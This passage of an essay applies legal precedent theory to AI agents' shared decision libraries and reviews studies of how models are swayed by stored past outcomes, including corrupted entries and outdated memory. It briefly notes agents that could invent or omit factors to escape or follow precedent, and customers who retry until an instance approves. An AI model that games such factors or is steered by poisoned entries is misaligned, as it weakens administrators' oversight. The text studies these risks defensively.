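| Unused report, decided the other way | recomputable, live | ASK: live | Makes the library inconsistent |

In the unused report case, the cache belongs to a report that nobody has opened yet. The only reason to ask for approval is that the rebuild replaces live rows. That reason also applied in the sales page case, but the fact that the data could be recomputed outweighed it, so the agent must rebuild without asking. Under the result model, the agent would have been free to ask.

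The noon rebuild would block orders, a factor absent from the sales page case. The agent can therefore distinguish the precedent and ask for approval, but it has to cite "blocking" as the reason. If it asked only because the rebuild replaces live rows, it would contradict the earlier entry. It could also follow the precedent and rebuild without asking, since distinguishing is optional under the model.

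If it does ask, its decision adds {recomputable, outdated} < {blocking} to the library. Later agents whose rebuild would block orders must then ask for approval too, unless their case has a further factor in favor, such as a backup.

The last row might come from a newer model that reads the database rule broadly. Its decision would add {recomputable} < {live}, which reverses the ranking from the sales page. The model has to follow the old entry or get someone with authority to overrule it.

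The reason for the sales page decision is absent in the case of the cache with the only surviving totals for deleted orders, because the factor "recomputable" is missing. A lawyer might still say that the agent distinguishes the precedent, but in the reason model the precedent does not apply to this case at all.

These definitions assume that the library starts out consistent, but a real one might not. Hundreds of instances may write entries at once, and two could decide the same question differently within a minute. No later entry can remove that contradiction, so the definitions, read literally, would forbid every further decision. A practical version would reject only decisions that add a new conflict, and would report the existing one to the database administrator.

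### Narrowing a precedent by changing its reason

The agent with the unused report could try to avoid the precedent by claiming that the sales page decision depended on both the shop's ability to recompute the totals and the staff's reliance on old ones. The second factor is missing from the agent's own case, so the precedent would not bind it.

Courts also narrow precedents. Under one British doctrine, employers were not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords once avoided it by reading earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. Mullins proves that if courts can narrow precedents this way without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. Courts can add to each stated reason until it includes every factor that favored the outcome, leaving only the facts and the outcome to constrain later decisions.

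Mullins argues that narrowing the reasons in a precedent is a limited kind of overruling. The later court cannot change the facts or the outcome, and it cannot make a consistent set of cases inconsistent, but it removes rankings that the earlier court established, whereas distinguishing only adds rankings. For a library, this suggests that agents should be free to distinguish entries but should need the administrator's permission to change the reasons in them. Mullins also thinks that the way other cases have treated a precedent makes it harder to reinterpret, but a new library would have few such cases.

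### Why similar wording is not enough

Case Law Grounding retrieved precedents by text similarity, which involves none of these comparisons. Text similarity can match requests that differ in a crucial fact, and it can also miss a precedent that applies. For example, a request to regenerate the shop's search index may share few words with the sales page entry but have all the same factors.

Precedent can apply in only one direction between two cases. In the result model, permission for a cache rebuild that blocks orders would extend to an otherwise identical rebuild that does not block them, but the reverse would not hold. A similarity score cannot express this because it is the same in both directions and does not show which side a difference favors. Searching by wording still takes little compute, so an agent can use it to find candidates and then compare their factors with those of its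 own case.

### Who chooses the factors

In HYPO and CATO, people coded the factors of each case by hand. Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus later built SMILE, which automatically identified factors in the text of cases. Building the underlying lists of legal concepts has always required expensive expertise, and Santosh and colleagues expect language models to make it easier.

Someone has to list which facts count and which outcome each one favors, and someone has to check which of them are present in a given case. Agents can do the checking, but the shop should not let the agent deciding a case write the list as it goes along. An agent trying to escape a precedent can always find some difference between the cases, such as the number of columns in the table, and call it a factor for its side. The reason model would then permit nearly anything. An agent trying to follow a precedent can instead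 leave out a fact that counts against doing so, such as that the rebuild blocks orders. An agent can do either without being dishonest, since a model that already leans towards an answer may pick out the facts that support it. Separate instances might also use different names for the same fact, so the comparison would miss the overlap.

Missing information causes a subtler problem. Mullins imagines a court deciding whether an airline may refuse a passenger's assistance dog. If the court does not know whether the dog was on a leash, it should not automatically conclude that the dog was loose. Even when a factor that would help one side is known to be absent, its absence does not always help the other side. In a trade secrets case, for example, the lack of a bribe does not help the defendant. An agent that does not know whether the old orders still exist should therefore record "recomputable"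 as unknown, and check before it relies on any precedent.

A related mistake is to treat a decision made for lack of evidence as a decision about the rule. According to Santosh and colleagues, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner noticed this problem in legal precedents in 1991. If an agent asked for approval only because it could not inspect the order records, its entry should not count as a precedent for requiring approval of such rebuilds.

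It is probably safest for the administrator to write the list of factors and for agents to mark each one as present, absent or unknown before they see any recorded outcomes. The list will have gaps, as the rule did, and an agent that notices an important fact is missing should tell the administrator. Yes-or-no factors are also crude, since a rebuild that blocks orders for two seconds is much less serious than one that blocks them for an hour. Some later versions of the reason model allow for differences of degree.

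Horty and others have considered using the reason model outside the law. His article *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons through many separate decisions. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes a talk in which Ilaria Canavotto proposed building norms for machines the same way, with a robot childminder as a possible application. This approach suits a library because nobody has to rank all the factors in advance.

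### Following a decision one thinks is wrong

The models determine what a precedent requires, but not whether an agent should follow a precedent it thinks was a mistake. This case matters most because, as Fallon (2001) points out about constitutional law, a court that agrees with an earlier decision can reach the same result on the merits. The duty to follow precedent makes a difference only when the court believes, or at least suspects, that the earlier decision was wrong.

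Equal treatment is the most familiar reason for such a duty. If the shop refunded one customer for a scratched kettle in March but refuses another for the same damage in April, the second customer can reasonably complain. Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, rejects this reason. He regards the usual principle of equality as a tautology, and the kettle example shows why one might think so. If the policy entitles both customers to refunds, the shop should refund both because of the policy, and comparing them adds nothing. If it entitles neither, the first refund was a mistake, and equality would require the shop to repeat it.

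Peters also rejects the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument from integrity, roughly the idea that a community's decisions should express one coherent set of principles. He concludes that only the consequences of following precedent can justify it, so courts should openly weigh its benefits against its burdens.

His argument is strong when the policy has a right answer, but weaker when the policy leaves the matter open. In that case the first refund was not a mistake, and the second customer can fairly ask why the shop chose differently for her.

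*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* raises another objection to relying on equality, arguing that truly identical cases are too rare for the maxim "treat like cases alike" to justify a system of precedent. Such a system matters because it makes decision-makers ignore even some relevant differences for the sake of stability, predictability and limits on their discretion. A fixed list of factors has this effect because an agent may not distinguish a case on grounds outside the list.

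Predictability lets people plan. If the shop's staff know that agents rebuild recomputable caches without asking, they can keep anything irreplaceable out of those caches. Precedent also saves the effort of deciding the same question again, though finding and distinguishing old cases also takes effort. *The Rule of Law and the Perils of Precedent* (Kozel, 2012) argues that following precedent can damage the rule of law as well as support it, so the net effect matters. If agents follow a bad reading of the database rule, they might be perfectly predictable and still do what the rule's author wanted to prevent.

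### When the deciders are copies of one model

Equal treatment matters to customers whether a judge, a clerk or a copy of a model decides their case. It may matter even more with copies, because two instances may give different answers purely by chance, while a human judge who departs from a precedent usually has a reason. Chance is hard to defend as grounds for treating two customers differently. The argument is weak for caches, because nobody has a claim to have their cache treated like someone else's.

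Predictability is also a good reason to follow earlier decisions, especially when the shop replaces its model and wants its rules to keep their meaning. It matters somewhat less than in law, because a company can change a rule and notify all its agents the same day.

The argument that following precedent saves effort changes more when the agents are AI models. Rereading a rule often takes a model about as little computation as searching a library and comparing cases. The administrator's time is scarcer. An entry she has confirmed saves her from answering the same question repeatedly, whereas an unconfirmed entry saves only some computation.

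Following another instance's earlier decision does not by itself make agents more accurate. Suppose each instance misreads a certain kind of case 30% of the time, at random, and a hundred such cases arrive. Without a library, the agents should make about 30 mistakes. If the first decision binds all the others, there is a 70% chance of no mistakes and a 30% chance of a hundred, so the average is still 30. However, overruling that one entry can then correct all the mistakes, provided that somebody notices the error.

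Precedent also limits the discretion of judges, who might otherwise follow their own preferences. An earlier copy of a model is a poor check on a later one because both have the same leanings. Precedent can still help against a customer who repeats a request until some instance agrees. A model that wrongly approves a request one time in ten will approve it at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. If the first decision were binding, a refusal would stop this, but a mistaken approval would also bind later instances.

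These considerations favor treating entries as binding if the administrator has made or confirmed them, and as only persuasive if no one has reviewed them. Caputo notes that in law, courts follow precedent both from higher courts and from their own earlier decisions. The administrator's entries resemble a higher court's decisions because she has authority over the rule, while an earlier instance has no more authority than a later one.

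An agent can also stop and ask, whereas a judge must eventually decide the case. An agent that follows an ASK entry it thinks is wrong delays the work and takes up a few minutes of the administrator's time, but one that follows an ALLOW entry it thinks is wrong might destroy records that nobody can restore. The shop could therefore make even unreviewed ASK entries binding until the administrator looks at them, and let any agent that doubts an ALLOW entry ask for approval.

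## Refund requests decided beside past cases

An agent that is allowed to reject an unreviewed entry can still be influenced by it, and by the wrong part of it. A careful reader first compares the facts of the past case with those of the new one, and adopts the recorded outcome only if they match well enough. Yao and colleagues tested how language models use the facts and outcomes of past cases when they decide refund and insurance requests. They changed the recorded outcomes while keeping the facts the same, then changed the facts while keeping the outcomes the same.

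### The co-op game on Steam

One of the requests comes from a customer of Steam, Valve's online game store. Valve refunds any game on request within 14 days of purchase if the customer has played it for less than two hours, and it offers to review requests that miss those limits. The customer bought a survival game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. After the purchase, an update removed the online co-op mode that the store page had advertised. The customer is over the playtime limit but has a decent complaint, so the refund is a matter of discretion.

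DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working from a paraphrase of the policy, approved this request in one of six tries. The researchers then added three past cases, each with the same complaint about the co-op mode:

- One customer wanted a refund for unspent in-game currency in another developer's game.
- One wanted a refund for the same game, but had a cheating ban on it.
- One had bought the same game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours.

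DeepSeek approved the new request in all six tries when all three past cases were marked APPROVE, and in none of six when the same cases were marked DENY. It also never approved the request when the cases had no recorded outcomes. In one approval, it explained that the loss of the co-op mode was a valid ground for a refund, "as in similar past cases".

The policy rules out refunds for the currency and for the banned player, so two of the three approvals had to be mistakes. DeepSeek was given those rules but relied on the approvals anyway. There is some logic to this. If Steam refunded somebody who had played for 120 hours, refusing somebody who has played for three seems unfair, and Horty's result model similarly extends precedents to stronger cases.

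### Nine real policies and six invented ones

The main test used the 65 requests that were borderline for DeepSeek, under paraphrases of nine public policies, including Steam's, Airbnb's refund policy, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. The person who wrote the requests also wrote six close variants of each by changing one to five details. Three of the variants deserve approval under the policy and three deserve denial.

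The prompt for each decision contained the policy, the request and either the three approvable variants or the three deniable ones, presented as if a search tool had returned them. The three variants were all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY, or shown without outcomes. This made six conditions, and a seventh had no past cases. In every condition, the prompt included instructions to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts. DeepSeek decided each request six times per condition, for a total of 2,730 decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna then repeated the whole test.

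A smaller test used 34 requests to six fictional organizations, three shops and three insurers, whose policies could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, but only in this test, where the past cases always included outcomes. The fictional cases are weaker evidence in one respect, because DeepSeek drafted the variants and the researchers treated its repeated decisions as the correct answers.

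The past cases didn't include reasons, limits or who had decided them, so they contained much less information than the entry about the sales page. No journal or conference has reviewed the study yet.

### Two effects from one table

The table gives the percentage of requests that DeepSeek approved under the nine public policies. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Facts of the past cases | DENY recorded | No outcome recorded | APPROVE recorded |
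|---|---|---|---|
| Approvable | 5.6 | 33.1 | 44.1 |
| Deniable | 28.7 | 59.2 | 73.6 |

The effect of the outcomes is the difference between the APPROVE and DENY columns, averaged over the two rows:

((44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)) / 2 = 41.7

Changing the recorded outcomes from DENY to APPROVE therefore raised approval by 41.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 31.3 to 52.0. The effect of the facts comes from the middle column, where no outcome interferes:

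33.1 − 59.2 = −26.1

DeepSeek was less likely to approve the new request when the past cases had deserved approval. Yao and colleagues report this effect as −26.2 points from the unrounded figures, with an interval from −40.0 to −12.8. This effect and the effect of the past outcomes both appeared in all nine policies. For Luna, the past outcomes had an effect of +32.7 points, and whether the past cases deserved approval had an effect of −21.0. Under the fictional policies, changing the past outcomes raised approval by 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Haiku.

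Past denials affected decisions more than past approvals did. Compared with showing the same past cases without outcomes, labeling them APPROVE raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 12.7 points on average, while labeling them DENY lowered it by 29.0.

In the table, correct past cases also made DeepSeek stricter on these close calls, whether they were approvals or denials. It approved 44.1% of requests when given three correct approvals, 11 points fewer than with no past cases, and 28.7% when given three correct denials. A shop that adds a library should therefore compare its agents' decisions with and without it, even if the shop trusts every entry.

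The most extreme approval rates, 73.6% and 5.6%, occurred when the past case had been decided wrongly. Legal reasoning could produce this pattern, since the approval of a weaker request is a reason to approve the current one, and the denial of a stronger request is a reason to deny it. But the past outcome changed approval rates by similar amounts with both sets of facts (38.5 and 44.9 points), so adding the separate effects of outcome and facts explains the table about as well.

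### How close the past case has to be

The outcomes of past cases strongly affected decisions only when the cases were near-copies of the request. In a separate run, DeepSeek decided each of the 65 requests beside its own close variants or beside those of another request under the same policy. For the Steam customer, the other request might concern a game that keeps crashing. Changing the outcomes moved approval by 42.7 points with the request's own variants but by only 9.0 points with the other request's, and the interval for the smaller figure reached down to zero. The effect of the facts shrank much less, from −29.0 to −22.3 points, so a loosely related case can still change a decision through its facts even when its outcome has little effect.

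Past outcomes had a somewhat stronger effect under the fictional policies, where the outcomes of other clear-cut cases moved approval by 15 to 23 points. Near-copies will also be common in a library whenever a question recurs. The shop's tables of daily, weekly and monthly totals would produce almost identical entries, and an early mistake about one table would influence decisions about the others most.

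It is less certain that past cases don't sway decisions on clear requests. The researchers tested 72 requests from outside the borderline group, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. Changing the outcomes of past cases moved approval by only 4.0 points, which narrowly missed the preset threshold for significance. But these requests had no close variants of their own, so DeepSeek saw variants of other requests. Those had little effect on borderline requests either.

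Luna's results suggest that past cases nearly identical to a request can sway a model even when it otherwise decides that request consistently. The 65 requests were borderline for DeepSeek, but without past cases, Luna decided 45 of them the same way in all six tries. On those 45, changing the outcomes of the nearly identical past cases still moved Luna's approval rate by 27.2 percentage points.

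Turning on DeepSeek's thinking mode, which lets it reason before answering, reduced the effect of the past cases' outcomes under the fictional policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Thinking also made DeepSeek stricter when it saw no past cases, lowering its approval rate from 54.4% to 25.0%, and this may account for part of the reduction. Every decision in the study was a single call on a short fact sheet. An agent that can query a database and check a doubtful fact may behave differently.

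### Why approvable cases lower approval

The facts of the past cases may have usefully corrected DeepSeek's decisions. The Steam customer's three hours of play stand out beside three customers who each played for less than two, and perhaps DeepSeek had been too generous before. If so, showing it past cases that qualified for approval should lower approval mainly for requests that deserve denial.

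Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone, then agreed on an answer for each. They decided that 19 should be approved and 20 denied, and that one didn't give enough information to decide. They also judged 20 of the past cases and agreed with the case author on all of them. Approvable past cases lowered DeepSeek's approval by 24.6 points on the requests the three people would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. These cases therefore moved the model away from the human answer about as much as towards it. With so few requests, the interval for the difference runs from −25.2 to 23.5 points, so a sizeable difference may have gone undetected.

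Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model identifies what the new request lacks compared with the approvable cases and counts that gap against the request, whether or not the rules make the gap decisive. The second is a contrast bias, in which good past cases raise the standard, much as an average essay gets a lower mark after three excellent ones.

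The explanations make different predictions when the past cases were approvable for an unrelated reason. Valve, for example, also refunds unused items from its own games within 48 hours of purchase. Such a refund has nothing to do with playing time, so discriminative inference predicts that it would not affect the decision on the survival game, while a contrast bias predicts that it would still do harm. The run with other requests' variants could not distinguish between the explanations, because in 52 of the 65 requests all the approvable past cases relied on a rule that the request's own variants also used.

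The shop's remedy would depend on the answer. If the agent counts irrelevant gaps, the shop could require it to name the missing factor and check it against the administrator's list. That would do little against a contrast bias, where the agent isn't responding to any particular gap, so the shop might do better to show it a mix of approved and denied cases.

### Wrong outcomes in the store

The influence of recorded outcomes on new decisions is harmful only if some of those outcomes are wrong, so the researchers tested a store with errors. They built a store of 468 past cases under the fictional policies. For each of the 34 borderline requests, a keyword search returned the three best matches, nearly all of them close variants of the request. The researchers then flipped the recorded outcome of a quarter of the stored cases and compared DeepSeek's decisions with those it made with the unaltered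 store.

A changed decision counted as +1 if it moved toward the wrong entries and −1 if it moved away from them. Suppose the search returns two cases that deserve denial and one that deserves approval, but the store wrongly records one of the denials as an approval. If DeepSeek approves a request that it denied with the clean store, the change counts as +1. The deviation in points is the average score over all requests, multiplied by 100.

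When the researchers flipped 25% of outcomes at random, decisions deviated by 18.3 points. When they instead flipped the outcomes of the cases that the search ranked highest, decisions deviated by 40.2 points. Flipping only 10% of the store this way raised the deviation to 53.3 points, because fewer of the wrong outcomes retrieved together canceled each other out. The share of wrong entries is therefore a poor measure of the damage they do. More than 200 mistakes scattered at random caused a deviation of 30.1 points, and fewer than 50 in the most frequently retrieved entries did more harm.

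In this test, nobody added DeepSeek's new decisions to the store. When agents write the library themselves, a wrong decision becomes another wrong entry, and the errors may build up over many rounds.

### Deciding the stored cases again

As a check, the researchers had a verifier model decide each retrieved case again before showing it to DeepSeek. The verifier used the case's facts and the policy, without seeing the stored outcome, and its decision replaced the stored one. In the full version, the verifier decided every case in a separate call. In the cheaper selective version, it decided all three retrieved cases in one call, and separately checked those where its confidence was low or the search had found an unusually good match.

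The table gives the deviation in points, with a quarter of the store wrong.

| What DeepSeek saw | Errors at random | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outcomes | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored outcomes, plus an instruction to work out each past decision afresh | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Stored outcomes, majority of four decisions | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Full check by DeepSeek | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Full check by Haiku | 3.9 | 9.8 |
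| Selective check by DeepSeek | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Selective check by Haiku | −1.0 | 9.8 |
| Facts without outcomes | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

Re-deciding removed most of the deviation, and the selective version did about as well as the full one. Voting did not help because all four decisions relied on the same wrong entries. Asking DeepSeek to work out the past decisions for itself barely helped against targeted errors, presumably because it could still see the stored outcomes. Hiding the outcomes worked well for random errors but less well for targeted ones. Some deviation remains even with no past cases, because the decisions used for comparison were influenced by correct entries.

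However, the check missed the goal the researchers had set in advance, which was to cut their main score by at least 70% when a quarter of the outcomes were wrong at random. It cut the score by an estimated 31% to 50%, depending on the version, and in each case the uncertainty was large enough to include no improvement. The figures in the table come from an unplanned analysis.

The verifier's mistakes affect the two analyses differently. The table measures movement toward the flipped outcomes, so these mistakes have no consistent effect on it. The planned score measures movement toward whatever wrong outcomes DeepSeek saw. If the verifier wrongly changed a denial to an approval and DeepSeek then approved the request, that counted against the check.

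The verifier makes these mistakes even when every stored outcome is correct, because it never sees those outcomes. With a clean store, decisions made after re-deciding differed from ordinary ones in 21.6% to 30.4% of cases, compared with 14.7% when DeepSeek repeated the ordinary decisions. The excess was statistically clear for only one of the four versions, but some excess is to be expected, because a verifier that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get at least one of three cases wrong 27% of the time. Re-deciding therefore makes sense only if the verifier makes fewer mistakes than the store contains.

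Replacing entries when a verifier disagrees with them would probably work worse in a library of readings. Most of the stored cases were clear, either because a single rule fixed the answer or because DeepSeek had decided them the same way twice. The shop's entries exist because somebody found the rule unclear. If a verifier decides the sales page question again, it may well reach a different answer by chance, and replacing the entry would bring back the inconsistency the library was supposed to remove. Overwriting an entry the administrator had confirmed would be even worse. A better use of the check is to have the agent ask the administrator to look at an unreviewed entry when the verifier disagrees with it.

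### Verdicts on the same case

A verifier must also not see the outcome it is checking. Anchoring is the tendency to move a judgment towards a value seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in models that grade or classify text. In the most relevant experiment, GPT-4.1 reclassified 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had already established the right answers.

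An earlier program had misclassified 222 of the items. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when the prompt included no earlier result, but only 11.3% when it included the program's wrong result. For the other 219 items, which the program had classified correctly, the researchers assigned a wrong label and presented it as an earlier result. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly on its own, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them, or 10.2%. The prompts with earlier results also gave an attempt number, so the label may not explain the whole effect.

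A warning to disregard earlier results reduced the switches to 4.3% and left overall accuracy unchanged. But in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 scored a summary out of five, the same warning did not reduce the effect of an earlier low score, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that the direct safeguard is to omit the earlier result. People are prone to anchoring too, so perhaps the shop's administrator should also decide an unreviewed entry before seeing the agent's decision.

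### Copying, denials and strong habits

The effect of outcomes also appears outside refund requests. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had models classify political texts using written definitions and the most similar texts that people had already labeled. Changing the labels on the same texts redirected the models' answers. The definitions weakened this influence but did not remove it.

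They also measured how much of the benefit of past cases comes from copying. On two of their three tasks, retrieved examples improved accuracy a lot, but a program that read no definitions and chose the most common label among the retrieved texts achieved 74% to 93% of the same improvement. Models may therefore mostly be adopting the majority outcome, as people had to do in Case Law Grounding. If so, precedents are only as good as the outcomes recorded in them. The main model was Mistral-7B, which is small and old, so newer models may make more use of the definitions.

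Studies disagree about whether past approvals or past denials have more effect on a model's later decisions. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a small model four worked examples before it judged whether answers about videos were right. In one collection, where human judges accepted 56.5% of answers, the model accepted 86.0% when three of the four examples were acceptances and 58.0% when three were rejections. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern with refunds. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested how earlier verdicts in a conversation affect later ones in 12 models, and found that a run of mostly negative verdicts had about one and a half times the effect of a run of mostly positive ones. A shop would have to measure which has more effect on its own model, because a wrong ALLOW can cost it much more than a wrong ASK.

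Temkit also found that the effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model was already unsure. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that models are harder to sway where they are sure. They asked 13 models to classify requests as safe or unsafe under various safety policies. Explaining an unfamiliar slang term often changed a verdict, but a policy that contradicted what a model had learned in training mostly did not. The study changed policies rather than precedents, but agents may respond to precedent entries in the same way. If an administrator writes an entry to correct a firm habit, such as reading the database rule too broadly, the agents may ignore it, yet follow a careless entry on a question where they have no firm view.

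### How the shop could show an entry to its agents

A precedent library is partly meant to let recorded outcomes influence decisions on borderline questions. But DeepSeek was influenced just as readily by approvals that the written policy plainly excluded.

The search tool could make agents compare factors before they see outcomes. It would first return only the facts of the retrieved entries, then reveal the outcomes once the agent had said which entries apply. The facts could still bias the agent, and nobody in these studies tested this procedure.

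The outcome field should also have more protection than the rest of the entry, since changing one word in it can reverse a decision. The shop could let agents draft outcomes but allow only the administrator to change them later, and keep a log of every change. It could also repeat the experiment on a small scale by flipping the outcomes of a few dozen of its own entries in a test copy and counting how many decisions change. Both that test and the administrator's review queue should start with the most frequently retrieved entries.

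## A content platform's case library when the rules change

A correct entry can become wrong when somebody rewrites the rule it interprets. Suppose version 3 of the shop's database rule lets agents rebuild caches only at night. The sales page entry, which an agent wrote under version 2, allows a rebuild at any hour. An agent that retrieves the entry in the afternoon will find that the facts match, and may follow it and break the new rule.

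Content platforms face this problem constantly because they keep revising their policies. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, that adapts to a new policy when moderators edit its stored cases. All four researchers list Xiaohongshu as their affiliation, so they have an interest in the system looking good.

### Six fields and a vote

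Each case in CaseLaw has six fields:

1. the original post
2. a structured description of it
3. an embedding, the list of numbers used for similarity search
4. a label, such as Safe or High-risk
5. the reasons for the label
6. a similarity threshold

The post, description and embedding do not depend on the policy, so they can stay the same when the policy changes. Moderators edit the other three.

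A model called NoteCap writes the descriptions. It copies six to eight suspicious passages word for word and adds the main claim, topic, subtopic and style of expression. Lu and colleagues trained it on 100,000 annotated posts and then left it unchanged. The embedding model also stays unchanged, which keeps new posts comparable with old cases.

When a new post arrives, the system describes it the same way and retrieves the 16 most similar cases. Each case votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the post reaches that case's threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the label whose supporting cases are more similar to the post on average. If no case reaches its threshold, a person decides. This improves on Case Law Grounding, which returned an answer even when nothing in the library applied.

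The researchers set each threshold by trying different values on posts with known labels and balancing missed violations against false alarms. Cases that only hint at hostility get higher thresholds, so they affect only very similar posts. No language model judges the post after retrieval, and the stored reasons are used only for audits. The system therefore gives repeatable answers, but it has no step that checks whether a difference between two posts matters.

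### The same post under two policies

Suppose a user writes that she misses her former boyfriend and cannot find a partner. The old policy treats some posts like this as low-risk antagonism between men and women, while the new one exempts posts that express sadness without hostility. The cases and numbers in the table are invented, and it uses five retrieved cases instead of 16.

| Case | Similarity | Threshold | Old label | New label |
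|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misses an ex | 0.91 | 0.85 | Low-risk | Safe |
| B: blames all men for a breakup | 0.88 | 0.90 | High-risk | High-risk |
| C: regrets a missed relationship | 0.86 | 0.80 | Low-risk | Safe |
| D: complains mildly about how men date | 0.84 | 0.82 | Low-risk | Low-risk |
| E: asks for dating advice | 0.81 | 0.75 | Safe | Safe |

Case B cannot vote because 0.88 is below its threshold. Low-risk wins by three votes to one with the old labels, and Safe wins by the same margin with the new ones, although the post and the models have not changed.

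Suppose the moderators overlook case A and leave its old label. The vote is then tied at two each. The Low-risk cases have a higher average similarity, (0.91 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.875, than the Safe cases, (0.86 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.835, so the post is still labeled Low-risk. A single missed case can leave the posts most similar to it labeled under the old policy.

Moderators find the affected cases by searching with keywords and example posts that fall under the revised rule. They inspect the results and correct the labels and reasons. They can also add new cases or raise a case's threshold, which narrows the range of posts it influences. The system keeps a versioned record of the label changes and the list of affected cases.

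### Accuracy before and after the change

Lu and colleagues evaluated the system using 50,000 public posts about relations between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four risk levels. They then introduced four exemptions, including one for posts that discuss a single individual factually without generalizing. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. They made 40,000 of the posts available to the library, used another 5,000 to set the thresholds, and tested the system on the remaining 5,000.

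They compared CaseLaw with five alternatives. Three used the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: one had only the policy in its prompt, one was given retrieved cases that nobody updated, and one was fine-tuned (trained further) on moderation decisions. The other two were Class-RAG, a fine-tuned classifier that also uses retrieved examples, and Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of posts deserving a label that get it. The table gives percentages averaged over the four risk levels.

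| System | Precision, old policy | Precision, new policy | Recall, old policy | Recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Model with outdated cases | 64.9 | 54.1 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 50.1 |
| Model with policy only | 49.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 |

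CaseLaw's averages hardly changed, though its recall for high-risk posts fell from 90.1% to 83.8%.

The comparison with the other systems is less convincing. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the new labels or updated the examples in Class-RAG. Judging by the scores, they may have done neither. If a system classifies 77% of posts correctly and keeps giving the same answers after a fifth of the labels change, it will be correct on roughly 77% of the remaining four-fifths, or 62% of all posts, plus a few that it used to get wrong. The fine-tuned model scored about 65%, and the same calculation for Class-RAG also gives a figure close to its actual score.

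CaseLaw, meanwhile, had the edited labels. If the changes fell evenly across the collection, about 8,000 of the 40,000 library posts got a new label. Relabeling them at a minute each would take moderators about 133 hours, not counting the search for affected cases. The benchmark is good evidence that editing a library can put a policy change into effect, but not that retraining on the same 8,000 labels would work less well. It also doesn't measure how many affected cases moderators would miss in their searches.

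Lu and colleagues mention practical application and describe how cases from online operation enter the library. Moderators check a sample from each batch of logged cases, and the batch becomes eligible only if they agree with at least 95% of the recorded labels. Lu and colleagues don't report accuracy figures from the live service or how often a person has to step in.

One of their smaller tests suggests that near-copies can weaken a library that agents write. The system's F1 score was 83.8 with 40,000 distinct cases and 72.3 with 5,000. When three-quarters of the 40,000 cases belonged to groups of near-copies, the score fell to 69.5, lower than with 5,000 distinct cases. Near-copies presumably take up places among the 16 retrieved cases and outweigh more informative ones. The shop could merge its own near-copies into one entry, and the administrator would then also have only one outcome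 to correct when the rule changes.

### The cost of leaving old entries in place

The model with outdated cases shows roughly what happens if nobody edits the library. Its precision fell by almost 11 points, but it still did better than the same model with no cases. An experiment with a more drastic change had the opposite result.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and repeated the simulation with 50 random seeds. The agent's memory recorded which tool had worked for which kind of task. Then, without notice, a different tool became the right one. During the full reversal, an agent with an append-only memory, which never removes anything, succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. In a version with real data files and software, the figures were 20.3% and 29.8%.

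The success rate was still 21.0% when the memory kept only the latest entry. That memory recorded only successes, so an agent that kept choosing the old tool had nothing to record about the new one. TEPA, the memory that Zhou and colleagues propose, also counts failures and withdraws an entry when too many outcomes contradict it. With TEPA, the success rate was 95.0%.

The researchers also give a condition under which an outdated memory is worse than none. Let ξ be the probability that the memory supplies an outdated entry, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the benefit from entries that are still correct. The memory does net harm when

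ξη > *b*

This probably explains why the two experiments differ. The new moderation policy left four-fifths of the labels unchanged, so *b* stayed large and ξ was fairly small. In the tool experiment, the reversal left little useful in the memory. The condition also suggests that an average over all posts hides the worst damage. For posts that the new exemptions cover, most of the retrieved cases may be outdated, because a policy change affects similar cases. Lu and colleagues do not report results for those posts separately.

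The agent in the *TEPA* simulation was a fixed program, so the 21.0% figure is for an agent that follows its memory mechanically. Language models do better, but they also miss changes. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had all the evidence it needed for 306 questions and still got 36 wrong. Models acting as judges attributed 16 of these failures to outdated information, though human annotators tended to choose that cause less often. In 55 difficult episodes in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory search returned the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

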